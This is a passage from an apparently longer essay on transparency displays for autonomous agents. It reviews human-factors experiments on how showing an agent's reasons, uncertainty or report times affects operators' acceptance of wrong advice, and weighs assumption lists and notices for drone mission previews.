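Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar experiment in which participants defended a base with the help of an agent. Fuller displays again improved performance and helped people judge when to rely on the agent, but this time they also slowed people down. The 2020 abstract describes the plainest display as a map with proposed routes, but *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of several such projects, says that display also included the agent's reasons. Both report the best performance with the fuller displays. According to the review, the participants in this line of work were college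 students, so trained operators might respond differently.

Operators may not like the displays that help them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. When the interface showed uncertainty, performance improved but usability appeared to fall. A programme that chose its preview based on operators' preferences could easily remove the most useful lines. Letting each operator decide how much to see may not help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that choosing their own level of transparency gave no improvement over a fixed level.

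### A true detail that made people less careful

More information doesn't always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured complacency by how often people accepted advice they should have rejected. Sixty participants, with an average age of 21, each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three missions of about half an hour, while watching the camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their command.

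A software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour six times per mission, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants could work out which ones from their commander's messages about whether a danger on the original route was real or had passed. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of twenty. The first saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog. The third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how long ago the information had arrived.

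The first group accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions, the second 1.14 and the third 2.65. Giving a reason therefore cut the errors by about two-thirds, and adding the time of the report brought most of them back. The time was accurate and looks useful, since an old report of fog is a good reason to doubt a detour.

The researchers' explanation is that the time was ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. That fits poorly with some of their own measurements, since the third group reported less time pressure and frustration than the second and scored better on questions about their surroundings. Perhaps the fuller message seemed to come from a more careful check, so people accepted it and focused on the cameras. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and with twenty people in each group the averages are imprecise (the 95% interval for the third group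 runs from 1.56 to 3.74).

The table compares the convoy experiment with the one by Mercado and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the average rates, gives the share of accepted recommendations that were wrong, so it is the most comparable of these figures to the 5.1% in the invented example.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Share of accepted advice that was wrong |
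|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy: recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 23% |
| Convoy: with reason | 91% | 19% | 9% |
| Convoy: with reason and time of report | 94% | 44% | 19% |
| Choice of plans: plan only | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| Choice of plans: with reasons | 87% | 33% | 19% |
| Choice of plans: with reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 11% |

The third level of display helped in one experiment and did harm in the other. One plausible reason is that "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" identifies what to doubt, whereas "1 hour" leaves people to work out whether an hour is a long time. But the experiments also differed in many other ways.

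Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants also received information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then made little difference to complacency overall. But according to the 2018 review, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency did worse than the others when the agent gave reasons, and no worse when it gave none. A preview that helps one operator could therefore make another less careful.

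### Trust scores and correct reliance

In the first convoy experiment, participants also rated their trust in RoboLeader on a scale from 12 to 84. The three groups averaged 58.6, 54.4 and 61.6, so the second group, which made the fewest mistakes, trusted the agent least. Only the difference between the second and third groups was statistically significant, but it shows that higher trust can accompany worse decisions.

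Higher trust can also accompany better decisions. Mercado and colleagues' participants reported more trust in the agent's recommendations with the fullest display than with the plainest, even though the agent was wrong three times in eight with both. They also made better use of its advice with the fullest display. A trust questionnaire alone couldn't have shown whether their decisions got better or worse.

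*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published since 2017 and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how well an AI system explained itself and how much people trusted it. Squaring that correlation suggests that explanations would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The result makes it unlikely that explanations generally increase trust by much, but it doesn't show whether the people who trusted a system more were right to do so.

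Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction that suits previews well, between "trust enforcement" (encouraging trust by presenting selected information) and "trust empowerment" (giving people everything relevant and letting them decide). The designers of the six drones' preview intended trust empowerment, but they came close to trust enforcement by listing four assumptions that happened to be true.

### An accurate list with something missing

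None of the experiments described here compared a complete list of assumptions with an accurate but incomplete one. The study by Mercado and colleagues comes closest. According to Bhaskara, the information on the agent's display was always accurate, even when the plan it recommended was wrong, so participants were sometimes in much the same position as the operator of the six drones.

But the participants had received messages that could expose the mistake, and even with the fullest display they accepted 19% of the wrong recommendations. An operator who has heard nothing about a market would presumably do worse. The participants also met wrong recommendations in every block, which gave them a reason to stay alert, whereas the operator in the first invented example has a 59% chance of seeing ten clean previews in a row, none of which hides a problem. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research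 in which people came to trust consistently reliable systems too much. For both reasons, the laboratory results may underestimate how readily operators would approve a bad plan in the field.

Researchers could test this directly by showing three groups of operators the same plan, which is flawed because one of its assumptions is false. The first group would see only the routes. The second would also see four true assumptions, and the third would see those four plus the false one, which would be marked "not checked". If the second group approved the plan more often than the first, listing only the true assumptions would have done harm.

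A preview can make operators relax and still be worth having, depending on how much harm the relaxing does. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 plans, an operator with no list or warnings studies the map closely enough to catch 30 of the 100 misreadings, so 70 get through. The operator might catch fewer seventeen hours into a long week. Now suppose the operator has the list and the checkers, and acts correctly on every warning but catches only 10% of the misreadings behind clean previews. The warnings stop 54 misreadings, and about 41 of the other 46 get through, which is clearly better than 70.

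With a represented share of 20%, the warnings stop only 18. The operator catches about 8 of the remaining 82, and 74 get through, which is worse than having no list. On these figures, the list breaks even at a represented share of about 25%. That threshold would be lower if operators relaxed less, so a programme that can't measure the share should at least measure how much less carefully operators study the map when the list below it is clean.

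### Notices that the list is incomplete

An easy remedy would be to print "other factors may apply" under every list. The notice wouldn't show which plans were bad, but it might make the operator warier in general. If that led the operator to reject one clean plan in ten at random, the unit would lose about 86 sound plans to stop about 5 misreadings, and the chance that an approved plan was wrong would still be 5.1%.

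None of these experiments tested a fixed notice, so they don't show whether one would change what people approve or how soon people would stop reading it. People probably would stop, since the notice never changes and usually turns out not to matter. Dewar meant his similar caveat for new readers, but the drone operator would see this notice before every flight.

The lines that helped people in the laboratory were more specific. One example in Bhaskara's review, from a 2016 study by Stowers's team, followed a statement of uncertainty with "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly". An operator can compare that with what they know about the man. The display that included such statements had the highest rate of correct acceptances, although the study didn't report whether the difference was statistically significant.

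A line about what the software cannot represent can be equally specific, as in "nobody lives outside the mapped buildings: not checked". Like the general notice, this line is the same for every plan, so it doesn't show whether today's plan is wrong. But an operator who has heard about the tents can connect them to this assumption, whereas "other factors may apply" is too vague to prompt that connection. An operator who knows nothing about the district may get no benefit from the line.

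Lines of this kind would compare well with better checkers even if they helped only modestly. If they helped operators catch 10 of the 40 misreadings that no checker could detect, without leading them to reject any sound plans, 36 misreadings would remain among 891 approved plans. That is 4.0%, slightly lower than the 4.5% with perfect warnings, and it would require a few sentences of text.

Operators might start ignoring these lines too, especially if there were twenty of them. The software could show each line only when it is relevant to the order. For example, it could show the line about people outside mapped buildings when an order mentions a village, but not when the order is to photograph a bridge. The market is a harder case, because nothing in "search the road north of the river" refers to it. Somebody would have to decide beforehand that any order involving a public road should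 bring up a line about crowds and local events, without attaching so many other lines to public roads that nobody reads them.
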